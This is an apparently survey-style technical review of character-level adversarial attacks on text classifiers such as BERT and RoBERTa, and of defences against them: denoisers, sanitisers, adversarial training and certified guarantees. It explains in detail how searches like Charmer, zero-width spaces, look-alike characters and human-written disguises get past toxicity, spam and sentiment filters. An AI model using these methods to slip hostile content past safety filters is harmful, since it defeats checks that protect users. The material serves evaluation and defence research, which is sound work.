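The denoiser's failures are harder to notice than a spelling checker's because, when it can't identify the words, it tends to produce a fluent sentence that means something else. It turned a heavily corrupted headline that began "China gives US regulators access" into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The recogniser left most of the same headline garbled, so a human reviewer could at least see that something was wrong. In a milder case, the denoiser changed "running in some grass" to "rolling in the grass" in a sentence about dogs.

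Keller and colleagues measured how well the denoiser restored text, but never ran a classifier on its output. The lead of 15 to 35 points is strong evidence that BERT-Defense restores text better, but it is not enough to estimate any gain in classifier accuracy under attack.

The system is also slow, taking 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer with a graphics card, compared with 0.1 seconds for the recogniser. Removing the GPT step made no difference in the test on pairs of random attacks, so a builder could probably drop it. Removing the edit distance did the most harm, since BERT has little usable context when most of the surrounding words are corrupted too.

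### Keeping some attacks out of development

A developer who knows Zéroe can add all ten of its attacks to the training noise. The denoiser's scores on Zéroe will improve, but they will no longer show how well it handles kinds of corruption it wasn't trained on. To measure that, a tester has to withhold some kinds of corruption until the defence is finished.

Eger and Benz ran an early test of this kind on RoBERTa itself, without a denoiser. They trained it on text corrupted by every attack except the one used in the test. The average gain was 4 points for tagging parts of speech, 10 for deciding how two sentences relate, and 9 for detecting toxic comments. When they trained on the same attack that they tested, the gains were 16, 20 and 12 points. Training on other attacks therefore gave between about a quarter and three quarters of the benefit of training on the tested attack, depending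 on the task.

Protection against unseen attacks also depended on which attacks were in the training data. In the tagging test, training on typos, truncation, dropped vowels, intruders or visual changes usually gave some protection against the others in that group. Shuffles formed a second group, and phonetic spelling formed a third. Training on full shuffles made the tagger almost 8 points worse against heavy use of intruders. A test that withholds keyboard typos will be too easy if the denoiser was trained on natural typos.

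In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) used a stricter procedure in November 2026. They attacked Laya, an open model that receives a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each. It is in effect a classifier whose labels the user supplies. They divided their attacks into build families, which a defence could use, and held-out families, which it couldn't.

The build family of character edits contained typos, upper case, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces. The held-out family contained twelve edits, including soft hyphens, invisible joiners, variation selectors (invisible codes that choose between versions of a character), combining accents, full-width letters and Greek look-alikes. Khan and P used only the build families to write a sanitiser, a set of rules that cleans the text before Laya receives it. Its rules for character edits remove zero-width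 spaces and convert Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words. Khan and P recorded a cryptographic hash of the sanitiser's code before producing any held-out results, so anyone can check that they didn't change it afterwards.

Khan and P tested the sanitiser with a version of Laya that labelled 87.1% of 566 clean texts correctly. Without a defence, the held-out character edits made Laya mislabel an average of 34.9% of the texts it had labelled correctly. With the frozen sanitiser, that loss was 23.7%. A second sanitiser, which Khan and P wrote with the held-out list in mind, cut it to 1.5%. Neither sanitiser changed accuracy on clean text. The edits were therefore easy to undo for someone who knew about them, and most of the loss that remained with the frozen sanitiser came from gaps in its rules.

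Even the frozen sanitiser's gain of 11.2 points probably owes little to new tricks. Two of the most damaging edits in the study were heavier doses of familiar ones. A zero-width space after every character cost 72% of correct answers, and a Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one cost 57%. The published averages only add up if both belonged to the held-out family. Undoing just those two completely would lower the average loss over twelve edits by

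(72 + 57) / 12 ≈ 10.8 points

which is nearly the whole gain. Anyone setting up such a test should put every strength of the same trick on the same side of the split.

Fine-tuning helped less than the rules. Khan and P trained one copy of Laya with 761 extra examples containing the build family's character edits, and a control copy with 761 unaltered ones. Compared with the control, the training reduced the loss by 5.8 points on the build family and by 3.7 points on the held-out family, where the control lost about 35%. The benefit was small, but it did carry over to the held-out family. More examples might have helped. All the results come from one type of model and from texts written by a language model.

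A broad set of rules seems a much better choice than training for invisible and look-alike characters, but not for dropped vowels or phonetic spelling, where no simple rule gives the original word.

### Disguises that people write

Zéroe's attacks and the edits in *Antares-Smaug* come from programs. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used such programs to generate disguised versions of offensive words, then searched real comments to see whether people use them. Of TextBugger's versions, 51.6% were in use on Reddit and 7.1% appeared in a set of 34 million comments on news sites. For VIPER, a 2019 program that swaps letters for similar-looking characters, the figures were 3.2% and 0.13%. The Reddit percentages are based on versions of only five words, but the news test covered more than 3,000.

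People follow fewer rules when they disguise words themselves. They write "democRATs" to add an insult, "de-pres-sion" with hyphens, "diiirty" with extra letters and "republikan" by sound. Le and colleagues collected over 600,000 such spellings and built an attack that tries them on the most influential words of a text. Against RoBERTa on toxic comments, the attack succeeded 84% of the time, and 77% of the time after a program had stripped all accents from the text. Stripping accents cut VIPER's success from 100% to 9%. A defence that performs well against VIPER may therefore have learned to undo changes that people rarely make.

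Spelling correctors have mixed results on these disguises. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, put one human-written disguise into each of about 2,000 online comments and kept the 1,339 comments that crowd-workers judged good. The table gives the percentage of disguises that each of three correctors undid, including one from NeuSpell, the neural toolkit of Jayanthi and colleagues.

| Disguise | Example | Google | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
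|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | stuppppid | 69.8 | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Missing letters | stupd | 75.1 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Special characters | st*pid | 32.2 | 80.9 | 44.8 |
| Mixed case | sTuPId | 93.4 | 94.8 | 86.7 |
| Mixed case that spells a second word | repubLIEcans | 95.4 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| All | | 75.5 | 72.8 | 58.3 |

The neural corrector came last overall, behind a simple spelling checker. It did worst on repeated letters, which people can read easily. Typical typo noise hardly covers them because it has only one error per word. A developer could add repeated letters to the training noise, but people would still come up with other disguises.

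However, real disguises aren't always harder to undo than artificial ones. In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 26,591 visually disguised sentences from emails that people had reported as Bitcoin scams, and restored them by hand to get the correct answers. They also used VIPER to disguise 298,989 ordinary sentences from the same source. They trained a BERT model that reads and outputs single characters on each set separately, and tested each trained model on unseen sentences from its own set. The table compares these models with four other methods by the percentage of words restored correctly.

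| Method | Real disguises | VIPER's disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level BERT | 99.8 | 95.3 |
| Spelling checker | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 |
| Reading each character as an image | 65.3 | 31.8 |
| Look-alike table | 55.2 | 33.7 |

The trained model is clearly the best, and every method does better on the real disguises. Scammers seem to reuse their disguises, since each distinct disguised word appears about seven times in the real set and 2.5 times in VIPER's. When Lee, Lee and colleagues trained the model on only 1% of the data, it restored 97.0% of words in the real set (from roughly 270 training sentences) but 53.2% in VIPER's (from about 3,000). The 99.8% may therefore be partly due to training and test sentences sharing the same scam templates, and a new campaign could be much harder.

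GPT-4o mini's score understates what a general language model can do. The model is small and older, it refused to process about 13% of the combined data, and if it adds or drops a word, the measure counts every later word as wrong. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in GPT-3, which restored fewer words when the disguises were ones people had marked as legible than when they came from existing visual attacks.

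VIPER also changes about the same share of characters in every sentence, while the real scam emails cluster around three levels, with roughly 8%, 33% and 67% of characters changed. Sentences at the lowest level mostly have accented vowels, those at the middle level have Greek letters, and those at the highest mix several alphabets. Someone building a denoiser could imitate this by sampling the corruption rate and the alphabet separately for each training sentence. Lee, Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained only on VIPER's disguises could restore the real ones.

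Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering that question in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. They derived rules from patterns in disguised reviews on travel and map sites. English equivalents of the rules would produce "krazy kat", "h@te sp33ch" and "fnuny sentnece". They applied the rules to ordinary sentences, trained three language models to undo the changes, and tested the models on 144 disguised reviews written by people. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, based on how many short runs of characters match the original.

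| Model | Rule-made disguises, before → after training | Human-written disguises, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 → 36.3 | 11.4 → 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 → 34.4 | 5.8 → 29.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 → 40.0 | 15.8 → 30.6 |

Training on artificial disguises helped all three models handle real ones. The gain on human-written text was about half to nine tenths of the gain on rule-made text. This is good evidence that synthetic noise is worth using when it imitates what people do. It is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has catalogued, because some test reviews came from the same sites as the examples on which the rules were based.

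The restored text was still poor. On the rule-made sentences, native speakers scored 82, about twice the best trained model's score, while GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 with five examples and no further training. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so a current general model may be a better starting point for unfamiliar disguises than a small denoiser trained on rules.

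## Testing with an attacker who searches against the whole pipeline

An attacker can send a text, look at the score, change the text and send it again, without choosing a type of corruption in advance. The score comes from the denoiser and the classifier together, so this search finds the denoiser's mistakes as well as the classifier's, even if the attacker doesn't know there is a denoiser.

### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

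An easy way to test a defence is to attack the bare classifier C, save the texts that fool it, and run them through the pipeline, where the denoiser W processes each text before C classifies it. In this replay test, the tester first finds a text x′ for which C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label, then checks whether C(W(x′)) = y. In an end-to-end test, the tester searches from the start for a text x′ for which C(W(x′)) ≠ y.

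The typos that fool the whole pipeline can differ from those that fool the classifier alone. Suppose "lovly" makes a bare sentiment classifier mislabel "a lovely film". The denoiser restores "lovely", so the pipeline passes the replay test. An end-to-end search might find "loely", which the denoiser turns into "lonely". If the bare classifier labels "a loely film" correctly, the replay test won't include that typo.

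An oblivious attacker is one who doesn't know about the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) argue that security against such an attacker is not useful. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences fail even against it.

Attacks also work less well against systems they weren't built for. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that texts built to fool one classifier were considerably less successful against another. Adding a denoiser also changes the system, so a test that replays old attacks can make the denoiser look strong merely because those attacks were built for the system without it.

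Replaying saved texts is still tempting because it is fast. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the TextFooler attack needed an average of 520 queries per item against a news classifier with ATINTER in front of it. At their measured speed of 95 milliseconds per text, an end-to-end attack on 1,000 items would take nearly 14 hours on one machine, while replaying 1,000 saved texts would take about a minute and a half.

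### How Charmer searches

Charmer is the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built in 2024 to show that character-level attacks still work. It treats a text of n characters as 2n + 1 slots, one for each character and one for each gap. It then repeats three steps:

1. Put a space in each slot in turn, or delete the space if the slot already holds one, and record the loss.
2. Take the 20 slots where the loss was highest, and try every character of the alphabet there, as well as deletion.
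3. Keep the version with the highest loss. Stop if its label is wrong, and otherwise start again from that version.

The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it becomes positive when the label changes. The attacker can make up to 10 edits to most texts and up to 20 to news items, which are longer.

For the 60-character review about "downbeat darkness", with an alphabet of 28 symbols, one round takes 121 queries to rank the slots and at most 20 × 29 = 580 to try the characters. The total is at most 701 queries, compared with 3,509 for trying every possible one-character edit. Two edits take about 1,400 queries instead of over 12 million. Ranking the slots again after each edit lets the search account for how edits combine.

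Charmer uses only the pipeline's output scores, so it still works when a word recogniser passes plain words to the classifier, even though that step would block a gradient-based attack. Its search is greedy and can miss combinations of edits that work only together, so its success rates are lower bounds.

### Two defences with and without the rules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on film reviews from SST-2, first with the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues in front of BERT, and then with BERT trained on robust encodings, which replace each group of easily confused words with a single token. They identified five rules that earlier attacks on these defences had followed:

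- edit each word at most once
- leave the first character of each word alone
- leave the last character alone
- leave words of fewer than four characters alone
- use only lowercase English letters

The table gives Charmer's attack success rate, the percentage of originally correct labels that it changed.

| Defence for BERT | Clean accuracy | Success with all five rules | Success with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
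| None | 92.43 | 96.65 | 100 |
| Word recogniser | 88.53 | 70.34 | 100 |
| Robust encodings | 83.94 | 0.96 | 100 |

In the first row, which serves as a control, Charmer beats undefended BERT almost every time even under the rules, so the rules alone don't explain the low figure for robust encodings. That defence works as Jones and colleagues intended when the attacker follows the rules.

The recogniser does much worse than in earlier tests. The attack succeeds 70.34% of the time, which leaves accuracy at about 26%. Accuracy was 53.2% under Jones and colleagues' attack, which could put a typo in every word but tried only deletions in longer words. The two teams trained separate copies of the recogniser, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a better search with at most ten edits seems to do more damage than a poor one that could change every word.

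Without the rules, both defences fail on every review. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to beat the recogniser and 1.47 to beat BERT alone, so the recogniser didn't make the attack harder. One likely reason is that a single well-placed edit can make the recogniser output a different word, while BERT alone still receives recognisable fragments of the original word.

### What each rule was protecting

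Abad Rocamora and colleagues then dropped one rule at a time and kept the other four.

| Rule dropped | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Leave short words alone | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| One edit per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Leave the first character alone | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22 | 98.09 |

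Allowing characters beyond the lowercase letters does the most damage. Jones and colleagues built their groups only from typos made with the 26 letters, so a hyphen or digit inside "miserable" produces a string that isn't a typo of any listed word. The encoder then outputs a blank, and the sentiment is lost. A space leaves two fragments, and each may become a blank or match a typo of an unrelated word. The recogniser can't rejoin a split word either, for the same reason it can't separate two joined words.

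The first and last characters matter because both defences assume they are unchanged. The recogniser treats "neautiful" as a word that begins with n. With robust encodings, changing the first letter can move a word out of its group. Allowing the attacker to change the first letter helped it more than allowing it to change the last, possibly because English word endings often mark grammar, so damaging them removes less meaning.

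Letting the attacker edit short words makes little difference, because a three-letter word has only one inner letter to change and few such words determine the sentiment of a review. The success rate against robust encodings does not change. This fits their design, because Jones and colleagues' own attacker could already edit short words, so the groups cover those typos.

The small effect of allowing several edits per word is harder to interpret. The recogniser was trained on one error per word and the groups cover only one, so a second edit should hurt both. But with robust encodings, the first edit usually leaves the classifier's input unchanged. The loss then stays flat, so it can't guide a greedy search to the words where a second edit would get past the defence. The 5.46% may therefore understate the danger, and an attack that tried pairs of edits within a word might do better.

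Cleaning rules applied before the denoiser could undo some of this damage, for example by removing a hyphen from the middle of a word, but they could not restore a changed first letter.

### Whether the rules protect the reader or the defence

The rules are meant to keep the text readable. An attacker who changes the first or last letter may make a word that carries the meaning unreadable. The correct label may then change too, so a different prediction from the classifier isn't necessarily a mistake.

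Abad Rocamora and colleagues answer that the rules protect every word, while the task is to classify the whole sentence. In "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", an attacker could make "beautiful" unreadable and the review would still be favourable. They also measured how similar the attacked and original texts were, using a sentence encoder that gives identical texts a score of 1. Against the recogniser, the average score was 0.90 without the rules and 0.85 with them, because an attacker without rules needs fewer edits.

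Their answer is convincing for most of these attacks. One or two edits rarely hide the meaning of a review, and "beauti ful" is easier to read than many typos that the rules allow. Spammers have also broken the rules for decades by adding digits, symbols and spaces. A defence that works only when attackers keep to lowercase letters doesn't address the original problem.

Some attacks that succeed without the rules are probably invalid because they change the text's meaning. Changing a first letter can turn "bad" into "rad" or "fun" into "pun", and changing a last letter can turn "not" into "now". The similarity score is weak evidence here because the model that produces it can miss a reversal that a person would notice. The true success rate may therefore be somewhat below 100%. Checking a sample by hand is a better remedy than banning whole classes of edits, which favours the defence.

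### What happened to image denoisers

Research on image classifiers went through the same sequence of confident claims and harsher tests several years earlier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser won a competition between defences by a large margin. A few months later, Athalye and Carlini ran a standard gradient attack, unmodified, through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though the attack could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack could also make the pipeline output any label they chose.

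Keeping the denoiser secret doesn't solve the problem. MagNet, an earlier image defence, was designed for an attacker who knew the classifier but not the denoiser's weights. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 denoisers, built images that fooled those, and tested them on the real one. The attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of small photographs. MagNet made the necessary changes 37% and 50% larger, respectively, but they were still small.

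An attacker could do something similar with a word recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues released their code, so anyone can train a copy and list the misspellings it restores wrongly, without querying the real service. Some of those misspellings wouldn't work against the real service, but the attacker needs only a few that do.

Carlini and Wagner also found that a denoiser can make an attack worse. When they attacked APE-GAN, another image denoiser, the attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and "restoration" increased this to 5.8. A text denoiser makes a similar error when it changes "loely" to "lonely".

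### Defences that hide their gradients

Many image defences looked strong because gradient attacks failed against them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three causes. Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, some add randomness that changes the gradient on each run, and some repeat a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven depended on such effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

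For a step with no derivative, they run the defence normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it left the input unchanged. A denoiser W is meant to return something close to its input, so if J is the classifier's loss,

gradient of J(W(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of J, evaluated at W(x)

The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, and in one case ten runs were enough.

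One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more of the random choices computationally impossible. Averaging over the choices cut accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to purify images, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN was a partial exception, as the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version of that defence would fail, and that its imperfect restoration of images hindered the attack.

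Designers then began to attack their own defences, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked, although the designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack built for an older defence without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were usually simpler. They recommend including any preprocessing step in the attack and, where gradients are poor, switching to a search that uses only scores. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so testers can't rely on one standard program and still have to think about the particular defence.

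These image results suggest that a designer's own attack is often too weak, even when the designer sincerely tries to break the defence. They don't show that every text denoiser will fall to 0%. An image attacker can change every pixel slightly, while a text attacker can make only a limited number of visible edits, and a defence can make many of those edits equivalent. Robust encodings held Charmer to 0.96% this way.

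### Rewriters and random denoisers for text

Blocking gradients does little to protect a text denoiser, because searches like Charmer don't use them. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacking the rewriter ATINTER isn't straightforward, because the attacker never receives the rewriter's scores and it is hard to force a particular change in generated text with a small edit. But Charmer never received the word recogniser's scores either, and any change that leads to a wrong label is enough for an attacker. Gupta and colleagues didn't explore attacks on the rewriter, and they advise anyone who uses it to check for vulnerabilities.

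Randomness is a greater obstacle to a search that relies on scores. DiffuseDef adds noise that makes the score vary between queries, and Li, Zhou and colleagues say this is why an attacker needs more of them. On news items, TextBugger needed an average of 972 queries against a classifier with DiffuseDef and 430 against the same classifier without it.

Averaging removes this kind of noise at a predictable price. If the score varies with standard deviation s, the average of m queries varies with standard deviation

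s / √m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the key word lowers confidence by 2 points and the noise is 4 points. The attacker can't identify the word from a single query. Averaging 64 queries cuts the noise to half a point, which makes the drop fairly clear, but the search then takes 64 times as many queries. A query limit would slow this attacker considerably, but not someone with a copy of the model. For that reason, Athalye and colleagues reject extra computing time as a measure of robustness.

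Success is also harder to define against a random defence, because a text that fools the pipeline once may fail the next time. Athalye and Carlini counted a targeted attack on a random defence as successful only if it worked nine times out of ten. Against a spam filter, however, one success may be enough. If a message has a 10% chance of getting through, a spammer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance that at least one copy arrives. A tester should run each attacked text many times and report how often it fools the pipeline.

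Li, Zhou and colleagues included two attacks that use the model's gradients, T-PGD and SemAttack. The table gives the percentage of texts that stayed correctly labelled. "Robust training" refers to the classifier to which they added DiffuseDef.

| Classifier | News, T-PGD | News, SemAttack | IMDb, T-PGD | IMDb, SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 8.8 | 41.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Robust training | 19.6 | 58.2 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
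| With DiffuseDef | 59.4 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 28.2 |

DiffuseDef helps in every column, but its 28.2% on IMDb is far below the 83.0% it scored there under TextBugger. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients, one of which is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. DiffuseDef shows the opposite pattern, which is reassuring, although the attacks also differ in the edits they make. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the five signs, especially if it injects noise.

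### Attacks that nobody has published

The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, whose literature search ended in May 2026, found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef. It also found none that had broken MaskPure, which hides random words and uses a language model to fill them in, or an earlier, similar method. For images, researchers have attacked a well-known diffusion denoiser by computing gradients through the whole chain of cleaning steps, one segment at a time to save memory. This lowered its accuracy under attack by about 20 points on small photographs.

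The lack of a published successful attack is only weak evidence that these defences are strong, because there is no sign that anyone has seriously tried to break them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable team has tried, and a 90% chance that such a team would break a weak defence and publish the attack. The chance of finding no published attack is then 100% for a strong defence and 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% for a weak one. Someone who initially gave the defence a 50% chance of being strong should raise that to only about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the increase is small whenever a serious attempt is unlikely.

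An adaptive attack on DiffuseDef looks feasible. DiffuseDef's denoiser is an ordinary network that runs for five steps, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through it, average them over many random draws, and use them to rank edits as HotFlip does. MaskPure fills the gaps with actual words, which blocks the gradient, so a search using averaged scores would be the natural choice there.

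The next table shows how researchers have tested several text defences. It includes robust encodings, although they aren't denoisers, because they were tested against the same attack as the recogniser.

| Defence | Did the attack search through the whole pipeline? | Was the attack designed around the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word recogniser | Yes, with Charmer | Partly, by dropping the rules it relies on | About 26% accuracy on film reviews with the rules, 0% without |
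| Robust encodings | Yes, with Charmer | Partly, in the same way | About 83% with the rules, 0% without |
| ATINTER | Apparently, with five standard attacks and no query limit | No | 25.3% of correct film-review labels survived DeepWordBug |
| DiffuseDef | Yes, with five standard attacks | No published attempt by May 2026 | 86.0% on news under TextBugger, 28.2% on IMDb under SemAttack |
| MaskPure | Unclear | No published attempt by May 2026 | No adaptive result |
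| ChatGPT and GPT-2 rewriters in *Text Laundering* | No, it replayed texts that had fooled BERT | No | 85.3% and 67.1% on film reviews under DeepWordBug |
| BERT-Defense | No, the corruption was blind and there was no classifier | No | Only a score for restored text |

The attacks on ATINTER apparently searched against the whole pipeline, but the evidence for this is indirect. TextFooler's average number of queries on film reviews rose from 95 to 137 when Gupta and colleagues added the rewriter, as expected if the queries passed through it. Li, Zhou and colleagues got similar results to theirs on news, measuring 68.0% accuracy under TextFooler and 59.0% under TextBugger, compared with about 69% and 61% calculated from Gupta and colleagues' figures.

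Athalye and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to exploit full knowledge of the finished defence. Even Charmer only partly meets that standard. It is a general search from which Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed five rules, and it does not use the recogniser's weights, vocabulary or fallback. An attacker who did use them could probably raise the success rate above 70.34% with the rules in place.

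## Deciding between a denoiser and other defences

Charmer, a character-level attack, fooled the word recogniser on every film review once the usual constraints on its edits were removed. Developers can also run such an attack during training so that the classifier learns to resist it. Unlike adding a denoiser, this requires changing the classifier itself.

### Training the classifier on attacks

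In adversarial training, the builder attacks the current version of the classifier at every training step and updates its weights using the attacked texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this to BERT on film reviews from SST-2, with Charmer limited to one edit. They used a loss called TRADES, which has two parts:

loss = −ln p(y | x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here x is the clean review, y its correct label, x′ the attacked review, and p(x) the classifier's probabilities for all the labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first part trains the classifier to predict the correct label, the second trains it to give the attacked review similar probabilities to the clean one, and β sets the balance between the two.

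The table compares this with ordinary training and with training on TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole words. The last two columns give attack success rates.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One character edit | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training with Charmer raised accuracy under a one-edit attack from about 33% to 69% but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 5.2 points. It did not protect against word replacement, and training on word replacement did not protect against typos.

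The word recogniser does much worse against the same kind of edit. Without rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to beat it, so a single edit was enough for at least 72% of the reviews that the pipeline had labelled correctly. That leaves the pipeline's accuracy after one edit at 25% or less.

The adversarial training that Pruthi and colleagues tried in 2019 gained barely a point, because the classifier fitted the attacked reviews in its training set but didn't learn to handle new ones. Training with Charmer finds a new edit for each review against the classifier's current weights, so memorising old attacks helps little. The two methods also use different losses and ranges of edits, and no experiment separates the effects of these three differences.

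Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Robustness in Both Domains* that the search matters. They trained the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers, and tested it on sorting news by topic. Training on random edits raised accuracy under a one-edit attack by 9.9 points, while training on edits found by a search raised it by 18.7 points, to 63.3%. The trained model also outperformed the original against attacks of two to five edits.

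The LEAF method is designed to make the search fast. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that does the most damage, then tries 50 random characters there. Attacking a batch of 128 texts took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, and the model trained with LEAF was only 0.4 points less accurate under attack than the one trained with Charmer. At those speeds, attacking 80,000 texts once takes about 34 minutes with LEAF and 20 hours with Charmer.

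LEAF also needs no task labels. It trains the new model f to give an attacked text x′ the same representation as the original model f₀ gave the clean text x, by minimising

‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖²

This defence shares one of the main attractions of a denoiser, because the new model can replace the old one without retraining the systems that use its output. But the builder still needs access to the model's weights, which a commercial classification service won't provide.

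After training, an adversarially trained classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one, whereas a denoiser adds work to every input. The classifier still needs rules for invisible and look-alike characters, though. Charmer's alphabet came from the characters in the dataset, so these results don't cover other symbols.

### Guarantees against every small change

Neither adversarial training nor a denoiser guarantees that a particular text is safe. Certified defences do, by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. One approach is to limit how much a single edit can affect the classifier's scores. Let g(x) be the gap between the score of the chosen label and that of its closest rival. If one edit can never reduce the gap to any rival by more than G, then for any altered text x′ at edit distance d from x,

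g(x′) ≥ g(x) − G · d

The label therefore stays the same for every x′ with d < g(x) / G. If the gap is 2.5 and G is 1, no combination of two insertions, deletions or substitutions can change the label.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate G by multiplying the limits for each layer of the network. With ordinary training on film reviews, one version of their classifier had a G of 129, far too large to certify anything. They therefore divide each layer's output by its limit, which brings G down to 1 or less. This severe restriction lowered that version's clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%.

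On AG News, their best classifier labelled 74.80% of clean items correctly. The certificate covered 38.80% of items against one edit and 13.93% against two. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.07% of items were safe against one edit, so the certificate missed more than a third of these. However, the certificate took a hundredth of a second per item, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds.

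The exhaustive check also gives some reason to trust Charmer, whose accuracy estimate of 62.20% was almost exactly right. The one-edit figures for adversarially trained BERT may therefore be close to its true robust accuracy, although BERT is a very different network from the one checked.

The certificate works only for small convolutional networks. An ordinary Transformer has no finite G, and a tokeniser adds another problem because one changed character can alter several tokens.

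Random deletion works with any classifier. The defence makes many copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words from each, and takes a vote among the classifier's labels for them. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text classification.

To see where the guarantee comes from, let q be the probability of deleting each word and μ the winning label's share of the vote. If an attacker replaces r words, the deletion removes all r replacements with probability qʳ. What remains is then exactly what could have remained of the original text. The winning label therefore keeps a share of at least

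μ − (1 − qʳ)

and it still wins if this is more than one half. With q = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the share is at least 52% after six replacements, but the guarantee fails at seven. The limit of six also holds if the attacker adds or removes words. Since μ comes from a random sample of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, usually 95%, rather than with certainty.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so shorter texts can keep more of theirs. The table shows its results with RoBERTa when at least 90% of the words were deleted. The last column gives the average number of word edits that the guarantee covers, counting misclassified texts as zero.

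| Task | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Word edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.02 | 97.73 | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 99.16 | 97.88 | 5.65 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.48 | 87.99 | 2.86 |
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 69.25 | 56.98 | 0.99 |

Spam is so repetitive that a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise it, so the guarantee barely lowers accuracy. Choosing among five star ratings depends on finer detail, so the defence lowers accuracy by 12 points and its guarantee covers less than one edit on average.

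These guarantees count changed words rather than changed characters. A misspelt word counts as one edit, however many of its characters the attacker changes. Adding or removing a space counts as two, because it replaces one word and adds or removes another. A guarantee of six word edits therefore covers six misspelt words if the spaces stay in place, but only three character edits if the attacker can also add or remove spaces.

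The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier 1,000 times to label each text and another 4,000 times to certify it. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so a builder could replace the classifier with a denoiser and classifier combined and keep the guarantee, but the denoiser would then have to run thousands of times too.

### Changing how the classifier represents words

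A byte-level model has no tokeniser to break a misspelt word into strange fragments. ByT5, which Google released in 2021, processes text as the bytes a computer uses to store it, so "beuatiful" differs from "beautiful" in only two of nine positions. But the input sequences are several times longer than with subwords, which makes the model slower.

This should help with accidental typos, but a byte-level model has the same weakness as a character-level one, since each misspelling gives an attacker another distinct input to try. Using bytes doesn't solve the look-alike problem either, because the Latin a is one byte and the Cyrillic а is two different ones.

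RETVec, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, uses a small network to turn the characters of each word into a list of 256 numbers. The network is trained to give a word and its misspellings similar lists, and the classifier then trains on these lists instead of tokens. Unlike the word recogniser, RETVec has no fixed vocabulary and doesn't choose a single correction for each word, so it can't turn an unfamiliar name into a common word.

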